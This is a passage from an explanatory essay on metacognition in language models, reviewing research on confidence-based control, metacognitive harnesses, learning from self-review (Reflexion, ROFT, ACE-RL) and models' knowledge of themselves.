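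value of computation = expected improvement in the decision − cost of the computation

Suppose a model has a solution worth 0.60, on a scale where certain success is 1, and each further pass carries a penalty of 0.10. If a second pass would raise the solution's value to 0.75, the net gain is 0.75 − 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.05, so the model should make it. If a third pass would raise the value only to 0.80, the net gain is 0.80 − 0.75 − 0.10 = −0.05, so the model should stop after the second.

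The expected improvement depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong and whether the model could repair it. Suppose a review repairs 45 per cent of wrong answers and spoils 5 per cent of right ones. If an answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the review raises that chance by 0.4 × 0.45 − 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.15, as in the example. If the chance is already 95 per cent, the same review would slightly lower it, even if the review used no time or compute. And if the problem is beyond the model, the repair rate is zero and another attempt is a waste, however low the model's confidence. A good controller therefore has to estimate both whether the current answer is right and whether more work would help.

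Looking only one step ahead can also mislead an agent. Suppose the next pass only sets up the problem and raises the value from 0.60 to 0.62, but the pass after that raises it to 0.90. After subtracting 0.10 for each pass, the first pass looks like a loss of 0.08, although the two together gain 0.10. Oh and Gobet describe models of human planning that allow for this by considering the later computations that each computation makes possible.

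The calculation itself takes computation. To learn that another pass would raise the value to 0.75, the model might have to make the pass, perhaps several times. If making this estimate reduces the value by 0.06, the model loses more than the 0.05 it could gain. The model could first estimate whether the estimate is worth making, but that takes computation too, and so on without end.

Agents can avoid this by learning approximations. In one approach that Oh and Gobet describe, an agent learns from experience which way of thinking suits which type of problem. In another, by De Sabbata and colleagues, the calculation happens only during training, through this reward:

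*R* = log π(*y* | *z*, *x*) − log π(*y* | *x*) − γ × (number of tokens in *z*)

Here *x* is the problem, *y* the correct answer, *z* the model's reasoning and γ the penalty per token. Suppose γ is 0.001 and the model writes 500 tokens. If those tokens raise the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the reward is 1.39 − 0.5 = 0.89. If they raise it only from 0.90 to 0.95, the reward is 0.05 − 0.5 = −0.45. Models trained this way wrote less on easy problems and more on hard ones. After training, they did this without the formula or the correct answer, but they may have learned only which problems look hard, much as the payoff learner learned which tones to avoid.

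### Ackerman's games

In work presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, Ackerman designed two games to test whether models act on their own confidence. A model never has to describe its confidence in these games, but does better by using it.

In the Delegate Game, the model first sees a record of 50 questions that shows how often a simulated teammate was right. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming to maximise the team's score. Suppose the teammate is right 60 per cent of the time, and the model has a 90 per cent chance of being right on half the questions and a 30 per cent chance on the rest. Either partner alone would score 60 per cent. If the model delegated the half it finds hard and answered the rest, the team would score 75 per cent.

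Ackerman had already tested 17 models on the same questions, which provided two substitutes for a confidence rating: whether the model had answered correctly, and the entropy of its answer probabilities, which is high when a model is unsure. Ackerman calculated how well each predicted the model's decisions after controlling for visible signs of difficulty, such as the topic, the length of the question and, for some models, the model's guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer.

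The correlation between earlier correctness and the decision to answer did not exceed 0.3 for any model on any of four question sets. For entropy, the strongest correlation was nearly 0.5. Squaring these figures shows that correctness accounts for at most 9 per cent of the remaining variation in decisions, and entropy for at most 25 per cent. Correctness is a stricter measure because a model also scores lower on it when its confidence is a poor guide to its errors.

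Newer and more capable models generally did better, and this trend was significant for correctness on three of the four question sets. The models were released between February 2024 and August 2025, so the experiments can't show whether the trend has continued since then.

Even the better models made poor use of the information they had. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever raised the team's score above what the better partner would have achieved alone, by 5.4 points on one question set and 8.6 on another. OpenAI's models nearly always answered too many questions themselves. Some models also followed misleading cues. For example, several delegated more of the questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those.

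Ackerman could not rule out every other explanation. The models may have used signs of difficulty that the analysis missed, or developers may have trained some of them to know which types of question they get wrong, though such training is less likely to explain success on obscure facts. The models also chose between delegating and the possible answers in a single next token, so a model might delegate just because no answer stands out. When Ackerman had some models decide whether to delegate before they could answer, the effect shrank but generally remained.

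The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answers. The model sees a question from the earlier test and is told that its answer was wrong, but not what the answer was. To avoid repeating it, the model has to work out what it would have said. Since models sometimes change their answers anyway, Ackerman also ran a neutral version in which the earlier answer had supposedly been lost in transmission. The score is

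(change rate − neutral change rate) / (1 − neutral change rate).

A model that changes 20 per cent of its answers in the neutral version and 50 per cent in the game scores 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. The best models scored about half of what perfect self-prediction would give.

A model could also change more answers by choosing at random, picking an implausible option or making its choices noisier. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini produced results on both multiple-choice sets that none of these strategies could explain. Even these models were more likely to change an answer if they had been unsure of it the first time. A model that predicts its own answers should show the opposite pattern, because its confident answers should be the easiest to predict and therefore to avoid.

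The Delegate Game provides some evidence for two of the conditions for a monitor: private information and an effect on action. But the evidence on action is only correlational, because Ackerman did not alter the models' internal confidence to see whether their decisions changed.

### A controller outside the model

*LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, published in May 2026, describes a more direct way to connect confidence with action. The researchers asked nine models to estimate their chance of solving each of 100 problems, both before and after attempting it. Both estimates were usually higher for problems the models got right. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the estimate made after the attempt had an AUROC of 0.745.

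The amount of reasoning had no consistent relationship to these estimates. Several open models wrote more on problems they were confident about. But Anthropic's models often wrote less when they were confident, as a model that acted on its confidence would, so the paper's title overstates the finding.

The researchers then built a program, which they call a metacognitive harness, that makes the decisions for the model:

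1. The model rates its chance of solving the problem without starting on it.
2. It solves the problem, rates its confidence in the answer and gives a short reason for the rating.
3. A small classifier combines the two ratings and either accepts the answer or orders another attempt. The researchers fit this classifier for each model on 100 problems with known answers.
4. For another attempt, the model sees its earlier answers, ratings and reasons, but not its earlier reasoning, and has to try a different approach. It can make up to four attempts.
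5. If there are several attempts, a separate judge reads their reasoning and picks one, without seeing the confidence ratings.

One question was which present-day Vietnamese province was the site of the Ming general Mu Sheng's first major defeat. Before answering, Sonnet put its chance of being correct at 0.30, and it then rated its first answer at 0.18. The harness used all four attempts, each of which produced a different province, and the judge chose the correct one, Nam Dinh.

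The researchers tested the harness on 1,859 problems in science, programming and visual reasoning. Sonnet's parameters stayed the same throughout.

| Method | Accuracy | Average attempts | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 48.3% | 1.0 | $0.29 |
| Longer reasoning in one attempt | 51.5% | 1.0 | $0.67 |
| Model criticises and revises its answer | 52.4% | 1.5 | $0.45 |
| Four attempts, then a language model chooses | 53.7% | 4.0 | $1.42 |
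| Metacognitive harness | 56.9% | 2.4 | $0.78 |

The harness did better than always making four attempts while using little more than half the computation, so extra computation can't be the whole explanation. But besides using confidence to choose which problems to retry, the harness passes on notes from earlier attempts, which could help even if the choice were random. A smaller experiment on 100 problems tested this by keeping the average number of attempts the same.

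| Version | Accuracy | 95% interval | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 44% | Not given | 1.0 |
| Full harness | 47% | 37–57% | 2.58 |
| Random retries | 45.7% | 43–48% | 2.58 |
| Only the rating after solving | 45% | 35–55% | 2.83 |
| Only the rating before solving | 42% | 33–52% | 3.06 |

The harness beat random retries by only 1.3 points, which could easily be chance. The ratings did help it decide which answers to accept. When it stopped after one attempt, the answer was right 76.7 per cent of the time, compared with 42.6 per cent for random stopping. But retrying repaired few of the remaining errors. Even a perfect judge choosing among four attempts would have reached only 53 per cent on these problems. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that Sonnet's ratings are informative than that acting on them explains the gain.

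The ratings may also reflect how hard the problem was for Sonnet more than whether the attempt was right. They varied 5.6 times as much between problems as between attempts at the same problem, and choosing the attempt with the highest rating gave 44 per cent accuracy, no better than a single attempt. An outsider who knew how hard Sonnet found each problem might control the retries just as well. This is a weaker kind of self-knowledge than that of Kepecs's rats, whose waiting times distinguished right from wrong choices even when the mixture of odours was the same.

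The researchers tested the complete harness only on Sonnet, the only one of the nine models to pass all their checks of discrimination and calibration. Some other models could rank their answers well but gave badly inflated confidence figures. The classifier could often correct for this, but the researchers didn't test whether the harness would then help those models as much as it helped Sonnet.

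### Building control into the system

Other researchers have tried to make monitoring and control part of how a system reasons. *Meta-R1* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) added a small model that supervises a larger one. *Before you ‹think›, monitor* (Oh, 2025) and *Think²* (Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma, 2026) used prompts to lead a single model through stages of planning and checking. *Metacognition as Reward* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write out such stages itself. The table compares each method with an alternative. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems.

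| Method and test | Alternative | With the method | What stayed the same | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-R1, 14-billion-parameter solver, three mathematics sets | 84.0%, solver alone | 87.0% | Solver | Added a 3-billion-parameter supervisor; 31% fewer tokens |
| Meta-R1, 32-billion-parameter solver, the same sets | 87.4%, solver alone | 89.5% | Solver | Added the same supervisor; 24% fewer tokens |
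| Monitor-Generate-Verify, Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 68.4%, repeated self-criticism | 75.4% | Model and problems | 38% more time; strategies compiled with GPT-4 |
| Think², Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.7%, ordinary prompt | 69.6% | Model and token limit | Prompt only |
| Think², Qwen3 8B, GSM8K | 91.7%, ordinary prompt | 91.7% | Model and token limit | Prompt only |
| Metacognition as Reward, Qwen3.5-9B, ten science and medical sets | 65.0%, DAPO training | 67.6% | Starting model and training algorithm | Lists of facts from GPT-5.1; a 397-billion-parameter grader |

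Meta-R1's supervisor first estimates how hard a problem is, then chooses a reasoning strategy and a limit on the number of steps. As the solver works, a program counts words such as "wait" and "alternatively". If they become too frequent, or if too long has passed since the last check, the supervisor checks for errors, loops and lack of progress. If it finds any of these, the program inserts advice into the solver's text, so the solver continues as if it had written the advice itself.

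When Dong and colleagues removed this supervision during solving, accuracy fell by 1.4 points on GSM8K and 0.7 on MATH-500. Planning and the step limit mainly reduced token use. No version gave advice at random moments, so the experiment does not show that the timing mattered. The paper's headline gain of "up to 27.3%" appears to compare Meta-R1's score of 70 per cent on AIME 2024 with a weak alternative's 55. The gain over the solver alone was 5.6 points, or fewer than two of the 30 problems.

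Oh and Gobet first published Monitor-Generate-Verify as a theory, without experiments. They argue that models often commit to a poor approach before they have assessed the problem, and that checking the result afterwards rarely helps them recover. In Oh's version, the model rates the problem's difficulty from 0 to 1, and its token budget for the solution rises linearly with that rating, from 400 to 800. It chooses one of 20 strategies, solves the problem, and scores the solution on four qualities, such as whether its steps fit together. If the average score is below 0.85, it tries again, up to a total of three rounds.

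About 70 per cent of problems took only one round, which fits the idea that assessing a problem first leads to better first attempts. But Oh didn't compare the method with just asking the model to solve the problem. In Elenjical and colleagues' tests, the slightly older Llama 3 8B scored 80.7 per cent on GSM8K with an ordinary prompt, which is higher than Oh's method scored. The two experiments used different settings, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but it remains unclear whether the stages helped at all.

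*Think²* tests a prompt that asks the model to plan, monitor its work and evaluate the result. The prompt lowered Llama's score on GSM8K by 11 points, and Elenjical and colleagues suspect that satisfying the format distracted the model from the mathematics. On CorrectBench, which tests whether models can correct errors, the prompt raised Llama's score from 52.9 to 68.1 per cent, but simply asking it to reason step by step gave 75.0.

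The paper also reports a threefold improvement in self-correction. Human raters found 24 errors in Qwen's reasoning with the structured prompt, and the model repaired 12 of them. With the other prompts, it repaired 7 of 43, but 20 of those 43 errors came from a prompt that asked for an answer without intermediate steps, which left little chance for correction. With step-by-step reasoning, it repaired 3 of 12, too few cases for a reliable comparison. The raters also judged the structured reasoning more self-aware in 84 per cent of comparisons. Because the structured prompt instructed the model to write about monitoring, this result is better evidence that the model followed instructions than that it monitored itself.

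Elenjical and colleagues also had the same model decide in advance whether each question needed the full procedure, which approximates the value of computation using little compute. On CorrectBench, Llama's score fell from 68.1 to 57.3 per cent, apparently because it mistook short but difficult questions for easy ones. A controller that relies on a poor estimate can therefore perform worse than one that treats every problem the same way.

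*Metacognition as Reward* changes the model instead of the prompt. During training, the model lists the facts it needs, writes a plan, solves the problem and, if it discovers that it left something out, adds the missing information. A grader then scores the attempt:

*R* = (*k* + *r*)/*n* + *a*(1 − 0.3*s*) + *c*

The problem requires *n* facts, of which *k* appear in the initial list and *r* are recovered later. The score *a* measures how closely the reasoning follows the plan, *s* is 1 if the model skipped the plan and took a shortcut, and *c* is 1 for a right answer. An attempt that lists three of five facts, recovers one, scores 0.9 for following its plan and gets the right answer earns 0.8 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.7. A wrong answer can earn up to 2, while a right answer that misses facts or departs from the plan may earn less.

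Part of the gain came from the large grader. When Chen and colleagues used Qwen3.5-9B itself as the grader, the improvement over the untrained model fell from 3.8 to 2.1 points on science and from 1.7 to 0.6 on medicine. Removing any one of the three rewards also lowered the scores, so grading the process helped beyond grading the answer alone.

It is less clear that these rewards train metacognition. Listing relevant facts shows knowledge of the problem, and the rewards don't compare the model's view of its own progress with its actual progress. The reward for following a plan could even discourage control. A strict grader would have marked down the student at the chessboard for giving up her list, even though she was right to do so.

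### Testing whether an agent changes strategy for a reason

*Agentic Cognitive Depth* proposes a test of whether an agent has recognised a failure or is changing its plan by a fixed rule. Researchers would plant different kinds of error in the agent's tool results and watch how it responds. The agent should correct its command after a syntax error, find another tool if the current one can't do the job, and question a result that looks normal but makes no sense. An agent that always retries the same command, or always switches tools, is following a fixed rule.

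The paper requires the change to happen within a single session, which excludes an agent that improves only when its developers retrain it. It also proposes varying task difficulty to see whether the agent adjusts its effort, and including tasks that have no solution. An agent that tracks its progress should give up on those sooner than on hard but solvable ones. The paper contains no experiments, but these tests would address a weakness in the studies above, most of which measure final accuracy, which doesn't distinguish well-timed control from extra help.

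Such tests apply to any system whose actions researchers can observe, whatever is inside it. A language model with a harness could therefore pass a test that the same model fails without one.

### The model or the larger system

If Sonnet does better with the harness, it may have gained metacognition, or it may only have become part of a system that has it.

One argument for crediting only the larger system is that without the harness, Sonnet still produces informative ratings when asked, but nothing makes it retry after a low one. It is like a student who monitors her own work but relies on a teacher to ask how sure she is of each answer and tell her which ones to redo. Another argument is that Sonnet did not learn the rule that connects ratings with retries. The researchers fitted that rule using correct answers, and they warn that it may work less well on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

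The argument for crediting the agent with metacognition is that an agent need not be just a language model. Most agents consist of a model and a program that runs it in a loop, stores its notes and carries out its commands. If the program counts as part of the agent when it stores notes, it arguably also counts when it starts a retry. People's metacognition also depends on parts of the brain that could not solve the problem alone. The harness contributes very little judgement, since it only turns two numbers into a decision, while Sonnet supplies both the ratings and the reasons passed to the next attempt. Nelson and Narens's account requires both monitoring and control, and the combined system has both.

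The second argument is convincing about the combined agent, but it doesn't refute the first, which is about Sonnet alone. A developer who puts Sonnet into a different program will get the ratings but not the retries. The distinction also matters for reinforcement learning, because results obtained with a harness can't show that training taught a model to control its own reasoning. Ackerman used games to test models without a harness and found a weak form of such control.

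Meta-R1 is a harder case for the second argument. Its supervisor is a separate model that reads the solver's text, so the combined system monitors its own reasoning only in the sense that a company does when one employee checks another's work. That may be enough to catch errors, but the solver doesn't assess itself. De Sabbata and colleagues' training comes closer to giving the model its own control, since the model learns to adjust its effort without a supervisor. To test whether it does so by monitoring its reasoning or by recognising hard problems, researchers could disturb its reasoning on an easy problem and see whether it works for longer.

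## Learning from a review of one's own attempts

The harness passed Sonnet's notes from one attempt to the next, but the notes didn't help Sonnet with other problems. A student can learn more than that from a mistake. After reaching 204, the student at the chessboard might check her total, which affects only this answer. She might write down that overlapping shapes are easier to count by size, which could help with the next puzzle. Neither of these changes how she learns. She would change that if she realised that reading worked solutions had taught her little about counting and decided to practise on unfamiliar puzzles instead.

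### Who decides how an agent learns

Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, argue that agents need this last ability. They apply the two levels of metacognition to learning itself, so that the lower level learns and the upper level monitors and steers the learning. The upper level has three parts:

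- **Metacognitive knowledge** covers what the agent can do, what a task demands and which ways of learning are available.
- **Metacognitive planning** is deciding what to learn next and how.
- **Metacognitive evaluation** is judging whether the plan is working and revising it if not.

Their example is an athlete who takes up a new sport. She knows she has endurance but lacks agility, so she plans drills that go from basic to complex. She tracks how many of her passes succeed and looks for a coach when practising alone stops helping.

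In most self-improving agents, people decided in advance what the agent would practise on and how it would learn. STaR, a method from 2022, has a model attempt problems and then trains it on the reasoning that led to right answers. Its designers chose the problems, and the program repeats the same procedure regardless of how well it is working. Liu and van der Schaar call this extrinsic metacognition. Metacognition is intrinsic when the agent makes these decisions itself during learning, even if people wrote the program that allows it to.

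They expect fixed procedures to fail in two situations. First, a procedure that suits one domain may not suit another. For example, keeping only solutions with right answers requires a way to tell which answers are right, which not every domain offers. Second, a procedure may stop working as the agent improves. They cite a 2024 study by Song and colleagues, in which self-improvement faded as models' ability to produce answers grew faster than their ability to judge them.

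Liu and van der Schaar's best evidence is Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays the video game Minecraft. It keeps track of its skills, proposes its own next task and stores each new skill as a short program. It did better than versions that followed a curriculum written by an expert. But Voyager acquires every skill in the same way and never considers whether another way would be better, so it provides support for letting an agent choose what to learn but little evidence for letting it choose how. Liu and van der Schaar acknowledge that few systems, if any, revise how they learn, and that nobody has yet compared the two kinds of metacognition rigorously. They prefer to divide the work between people and agents, because an agent without guidance could get stuck in unproductive loops or drift away from what people want.

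### Karpathy's proposal

In July 2025, a few months before his interview with Patel, Karpathy posted a sketch of how a model might learn from reviewing its own work:

1. The model makes several attempts at a task, and each attempt gets a reward.
2. A program puts the attempts and their rewards into a single context, the text that the model can read at one time.
3. A prompt asks the model what went well, what went badly and what it should do differently.
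4. The model writes a short lesson. The program adds it to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before every task, or to a collection of lessons.
5. Later training moves the lessons into the model's weights, so that the list doesn't grow forever.

Karpathy's example was counting the letters in a word, which is hard for models because they read tokens, not letters. Anthropic had dealt with this by instructing Claude in its system prompt to count step by step. Karpathy wanted models to find such instructions through practice, without an engineer writing them. The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"* reports that he called this "system prompt learning" and compared it to sleep, when the brain consolidates what it has learned.

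Lessons are appealing because they can carry much more information than a score. A right-or-wrong result carries at most one bit, however long the attempt was. Claude Shannon estimated that English text carries about one bit per letter, so a 40-word lesson might contain about 240 bits.

That comparison overstates how much information the lesson carries, because most of those bits only encode its wording. It is fairer to count the possibilities the lesson rules out. If an attempt has 100 steps and the lesson correctly identifies the one that went wrong, it supplies log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits. If it also identifies the right repair among 30 plausible ones, it supplies another 4.9. The total of 11.5 bits is about 60 times the 0.19 bits that a result carries when 3% of attempts succeed.

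This information must come from a source such as error messages, differences between the attempts or the model's existing knowledge. A lesson's length does not show whether it identifies the step that caused the failure.

### Lessons kept as text

Reflexion, published by Noah Shinn and colleagues in 2023, was a predecessor of Karpathy's first four steps. After a failed attempt, a language model wrote a short reflection on what had gone wrong and read it before trying the same task again. The model's weights never changed. With Reflexion, an agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation, and GPT-4's success rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, rose from 80 to 91 per cent.

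On MBPP, another set of programming problems, Reflexion slightly lowered GPT-4's score, from 80.1 to 77.1 per cent. The model checked its programs with tests it had written itself, and 16.3 per cent of the programs that passed those tests on MBPP were wrong, compared with 1.4 per cent on HumanEval. When a wrong program passed, the model had no failure to reflect on, so Reflexion's weak point here was monitoring.

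Liu and van der Schaar classify Reflexion as reflection on a task, because each lesson concerns the task that produced it. *Metacognitive Reuse* (2025), by Aniket Didolkar and colleagues, describes a method whose lessons carry over to other problems. A model solves a problem, reviews its solution and extracts "behaviours", each with a name and a one-sentence instruction. One of them, systematic counting, resembles what the chessboard student learned. The behaviours go into a handbook, and the model receives relevant entries when it works on a new problem.

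The handbook reduced reasoning tokens by up to 46 per cent, with equal or better accuracy. When a model used behaviours drawn from its own earlier attempts, its accuracy was up to 10 per cent higher than when it only criticised and revised its answers. Training models on solutions written with the handbook's help, which corresponds to Karpathy's fifth step, also worked better than training them on ordinary solutions.

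Much of the benefit seems to come from not having to derive the same things again, so the handbook is more like a good formula sheet than a diagnosis of mistakes. A handbook can also spread an error that would otherwise affect only one solution. If the model extracts a behaviour from a flawed solution, it carries the flaw into every later problem for which it retrieves that entry.

### Lessons trained into the weights

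Several methods from 2026 train a model on its own revisions so that it no longer needs the lesson in its prompt. In ERL, from Shi and colleagues, a model that fails reads its attempt and the feedback, rewrites the prompt and tries again. Training rewards the rewritten prompt according to how well the retry does. It also teaches the model to produce the successful retry from the original prompt alone.

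*Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) compared ERL with ordinary training (GRPO) and found no advantage for ERL. Each model had three tries per task. On Mastermind, a code-breaking game, ERL scored 0.615 and GRPO roughly 0.68. On a set of software repairs, ERL scored 0.234 and GRPO 0.245, a difference well within the margin of error. This is weak evidence against ERL, because the models were small and Kim and colleagues were testing it as a rival to their own method.

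*SRPO* (2026) turns the lesson into a score for every token. The model reviews its attempt and the result, then writes a lesson. The same model then acts as its own teacher by rereading the attempt with the lesson in context. Suppose the model gave a probability of 0.4 to the token that began a bad substitution, but gives it only 0.05 after reading the lesson. Training pushes the first probability towards the second. This provides more detailed feedback than a final score, but it relies entirely on the lesson being correct. If the lesson wrongly identifies a sound step as a mistake, training lowers the probability of the tokens in that step.

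*ROSS* (2026) uses review to address Karpathy's complaint that training reinforces the wrong turns in successful attempts. A language model marks the passages of a correct solution that are worth imitating, and training uses only those. It is told to keep valid checks, even redundant ones, and to leave out false assumptions, arithmetic errors, abandoned approaches, and remarks that prompt a correction but can't be separated from the mistake. A model trained this way may therefore reason more cleanly but get less practice at recovering from its own errors.

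### Training on explanations alone

In *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt software repairs and then write an explanation of each attempt. They prompted it to give an important decision, the evidence for or against it, a correction if necessary, and the circumstances in which the lesson would apply. They then trained the model to predict only the explanations, not the solutions. The model received no lessons and wrote no reviews when it faced new tasks, so any improvement had to come from the changes to its weights.

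They call this Retrospection-Only Fine-Tuning (ROFT), and compared it with GRPO on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems.

| Model and method | Updates | Training time | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, before training | 0 | None | 44.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, ROFT | 10 | 1.29 hours | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, GRPO | 40 | 8.30 hours | 48.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ROFT | 20 | 1.93 hours | 58.8% |
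| Qwen3.5-9B, GRPO | 20 | 5.33 hours | 55.8% |

The smaller model's one-point lead amounts to five problems, so the two methods performed about equally well, but ROFT took a sixth of the time. The researchers had also chosen training problems that the untrained model solved only some of the time, which suited GRPO. The paper gives ROFT's score on the harder SWE-bench Pro as 26.8 per cent in one place and 29.0 per cent in another, against 25.3 per cent for GRPO.

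ROFT can also train a model when every attempt fails, a case in which GRPO gets no signal. Light and colleagues trained the model on individual problems that it had failed in all 64 attempts. After 40 updates, it solved one of them 1.75 per cent of the time and another 3.29 per cent. These rates are tiny, but they would give GRPO some successes to learn from.

To test whether the explanations assigned credit to the right steps, the researchers had GPT-6 Astra label each turn in a set of recorded attempts as correct or incorrect. After ten updates of ROFT, 32 per cent of the correct turns had become more likely, compared with 21 per cent of the incorrect ones. With GRPO, the shares were nearly equal, at 44 and 45 per cent. This is roughly the difference Karpathy had predicted between learning from a review and learning from a single score, although the labels are another model's judgement.

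The content of the explanations evidently affected what the model learned. When training gave double weight to the passages that contained corrections, the model solved 54.4 per cent of a set of practice problems after one update, compared with 50.6 per cent with equal weights. Asking the model to explain how it could have solved a problem more directly made its later attempts about 12 per cent shorter, without a penalty for length.

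However, the model reached 49.2 per cent after 20 updates whether or not it was told if its attempt had succeeded. Light and colleagues suspect that it could judge its attempts well enough from the tests it had run itself. Or the explanations may have been useful mainly for what they contained about software, in which case judging the outcome correctly would matter less. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities.

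ROFT has no step that rejects bad explanations. Light and colleagues warn that an agent could reinforce plausible but mistaken explanations, and they say the next challenge is choosing which explanations to learn from. Progress on the training problems also levelled off after about 20 updates, perhaps because the model kept getting familiar tasks and writing much the same things about them.

### Rewarding the lessons that help

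One way to filter out bad lessons is to test them. Suppose a model draws 100 lessons from its attempts, 70 of them correct. The next attempt has a 50 per cent chance of success if it uses a correct lesson and a 20 per cent chance if it uses a mistaken one. If the model keeps a lesson only when the next attempt succeeds, it keeps on average 35 correct lessons and 6 mistaken ones. This raises the share of correct lessons from 70 to about 85 per cent, but it also discards half of the correct lessons.

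Kim and colleagues use such trials to train the model to write better lessons. Their method, ACE-RL, uses one model in three roles. The actor attempts the task, the reflector reads the attempt and writes down an insight, and the curator edits a short playbook that the actor reads next time. For each task, the model makes four attempts, writes two reflections on one of them and turns these into up to four edited playbooks. A new attempt with each playbook provides that playbook's reward. Training compares reflections on the same attempt, so a good reflection on a failed attempt can still earn a positive advantage.

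The results suggest that a model doesn't learn to review its work just by getting better at the work. Kim and colleagues gave a model trained with ordinary GRPO eight consecutive attempts at each task, with its own playbook of lessons. It solved fewer tasks this way than in eight independent attempts without the playbook. In one example, it never changed the playbook. The model trained with ACE-RL kept improving from attempt to attempt and eventually solved more tasks than the eight independent attempts did.

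A successful trial doesn't prove that the diagnosis was right. Each playbook concerns a single task, so a note about where to find missing data earns the same reward as an insight into why the attempt failed. Single trials are also noisy. With the success rates above, a mistaken lesson will succeed where a correct one fails in 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 per cent of comparisons. An edit that leaves the playbook unchanged always scores zero, so the model gets no reward for recognising that its notes are already good enough.

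### Whether a fixed loop is enough

The strongest reply to Liu and van der Schaar is that all of these methods work, even though people designed their loops. In a loop as general as "try, review, write a lesson, test it", the model supplies the content of the lessons, and nearly all the adaptation may have to happen in that content. ACE-RL shows that a model can get better at reviewing inside a loop that never changes. An agent also can't revise everything about how it learns, because some rule for making the revisions has to stay fixed.

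Recent models also learn from practice better than earlier ones. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, a report from the research organisation Epoch AI, Ou reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. This result supports the reply, because getting better at one game doesn't require a new way of learning, but it doesn't test the situations that worry Liu and van der Schaar.

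Light and colleagues' experiments come closer to those situations. Between 40 and 90 GRPO updates, the reward on the training problems kept rising while the score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 48.0 to 46.0 per cent. An athlete whose match results declined while her drills improved would change her training. The program had no step for changing its training in response, and people had to discover the problem. A defender of fixed loops could reply that the program only needed another rule, such as stopping when the score on unseen problems falls. Liu and van der Schaar could answer that someone has to foresee each such problem and write the rule.

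For tasks whose results a computer can check, a fixed loop with a few sensible rules is probably enough for now. The case for intrinsic metacognition is stronger when tasks keep changing and nobody knows in advance which rules will be needed. Liu and van der Schaar suggest testing this by comparing an agent's decisions with the alternatives it rejected. For example, researchers could let an agent choose between written notes and further training for an unfamiliar task, then try both to see whether it chose the better one.

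### What models know about themselves after training

To choose well, an agent needs reasonably accurate metacognitive knowledge, which some of the best current models seem to lack. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, December 5, 2026) presents "quick experimental results" from asking recent Claude and OpenAI models which model they thought they were. The models could give several guesses with probabilities, but had no system prompt, which is where a model normally finds out which model it is. They knew their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their size or version.

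They were also poor judges of their own ability, and recent models underestimated it. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, and the much smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability. When Variengien then gave models access to the web and let them write code to test themselves, they barely changed their estimates. Most of the changes came from models working out when their training data ended and inferring that they must have been released after that date.

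Variengien finds this striking because these models have practised on millions of hard problems in reinforcement learning, yet seem to have learned little about themselves from it. The post suggests that their picture of themselves comes more from training text about earlier models. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines* (Shankar, 2026) fits this suggestion, since it uses models' answers about their identity as clues to when they were trained.

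A simple explanation is that updates based on outcome rewards change the probabilities of tokens but don't add a record of which problems the model solved. Similarly, a person who practised the piano every day but remembered none of it might play well and still describe herself as a beginner. The model would lack some metacognitive knowledge, but it could still be good at noticing errors during a task.

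Other explanations don't involve self-monitoring. Companies choose version numbers, so a model couldn't work out whether it was Opus 5 or Opus 5.5 by examining its own reasoning. To estimate its score on an index, a model has to know the scale and how other recent models did, and its training data may not include this. Developers may also have trained models to be modest. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) found that eight open models wrote more disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" when their input had standard chat formatting, and more phrases such as "I feel" when it didn't. Those models had at most 9 billion parameters, but the result shows that a model's description of itself can depend on how the input is formatted.

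The failure to update after self-testing is harder to explain away, because the models had new evidence. But their tests may have been too easy to distinguish a strong model from a weak one, in which case they were right not to change their estimates much. A better experiment would give each model its own results and those of other named models on a fixed set of hard problems, then ask it to predict its score on the next set. The experiment could also include a model trained with ROFT, which has at least learned from written accounts of its own successes and failures. If the missing record is the cause, that model should predict its scores better than one trained only on rewards.

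## Whether models can observe their own internal states

A model that is wrong about its own version number might still have access to its current internal states, just as a person can misjudge her talents and still know that she is thinking about lunch. Introspection is knowledge of one's internal states that comes from those states and not from outside evidence about oneself. There is a good argument that asking a language model about its internal states, the obvious test for introspection, provides very little evidence.

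### The mimicry argument

Ackerman's warning that models can borrow introspection from human writing rests on an argument with four steps:

1. People have filled books, diaries and websites with descriptions of their own thoughts, doubts and feelings.
2. Training teaches a model to produce text like the text people have written.
3. A model would therefore describe its inner states fluently whether or not it could observe them.
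4. So the description alone is no evidence that the model has observed anything.

The last step relies on the rule that evidence can't distinguish two possibilities if it is equally likely under both. If a model that observes itself and one that doesn't would both write "I feel unsure" nine times in ten, the sentence doesn't help tell them apart. But the argument doesn't show that models can't observe themselves. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, accepts that conversation can't settle the matter and adds that a model that often makes things up may still introspect at times.

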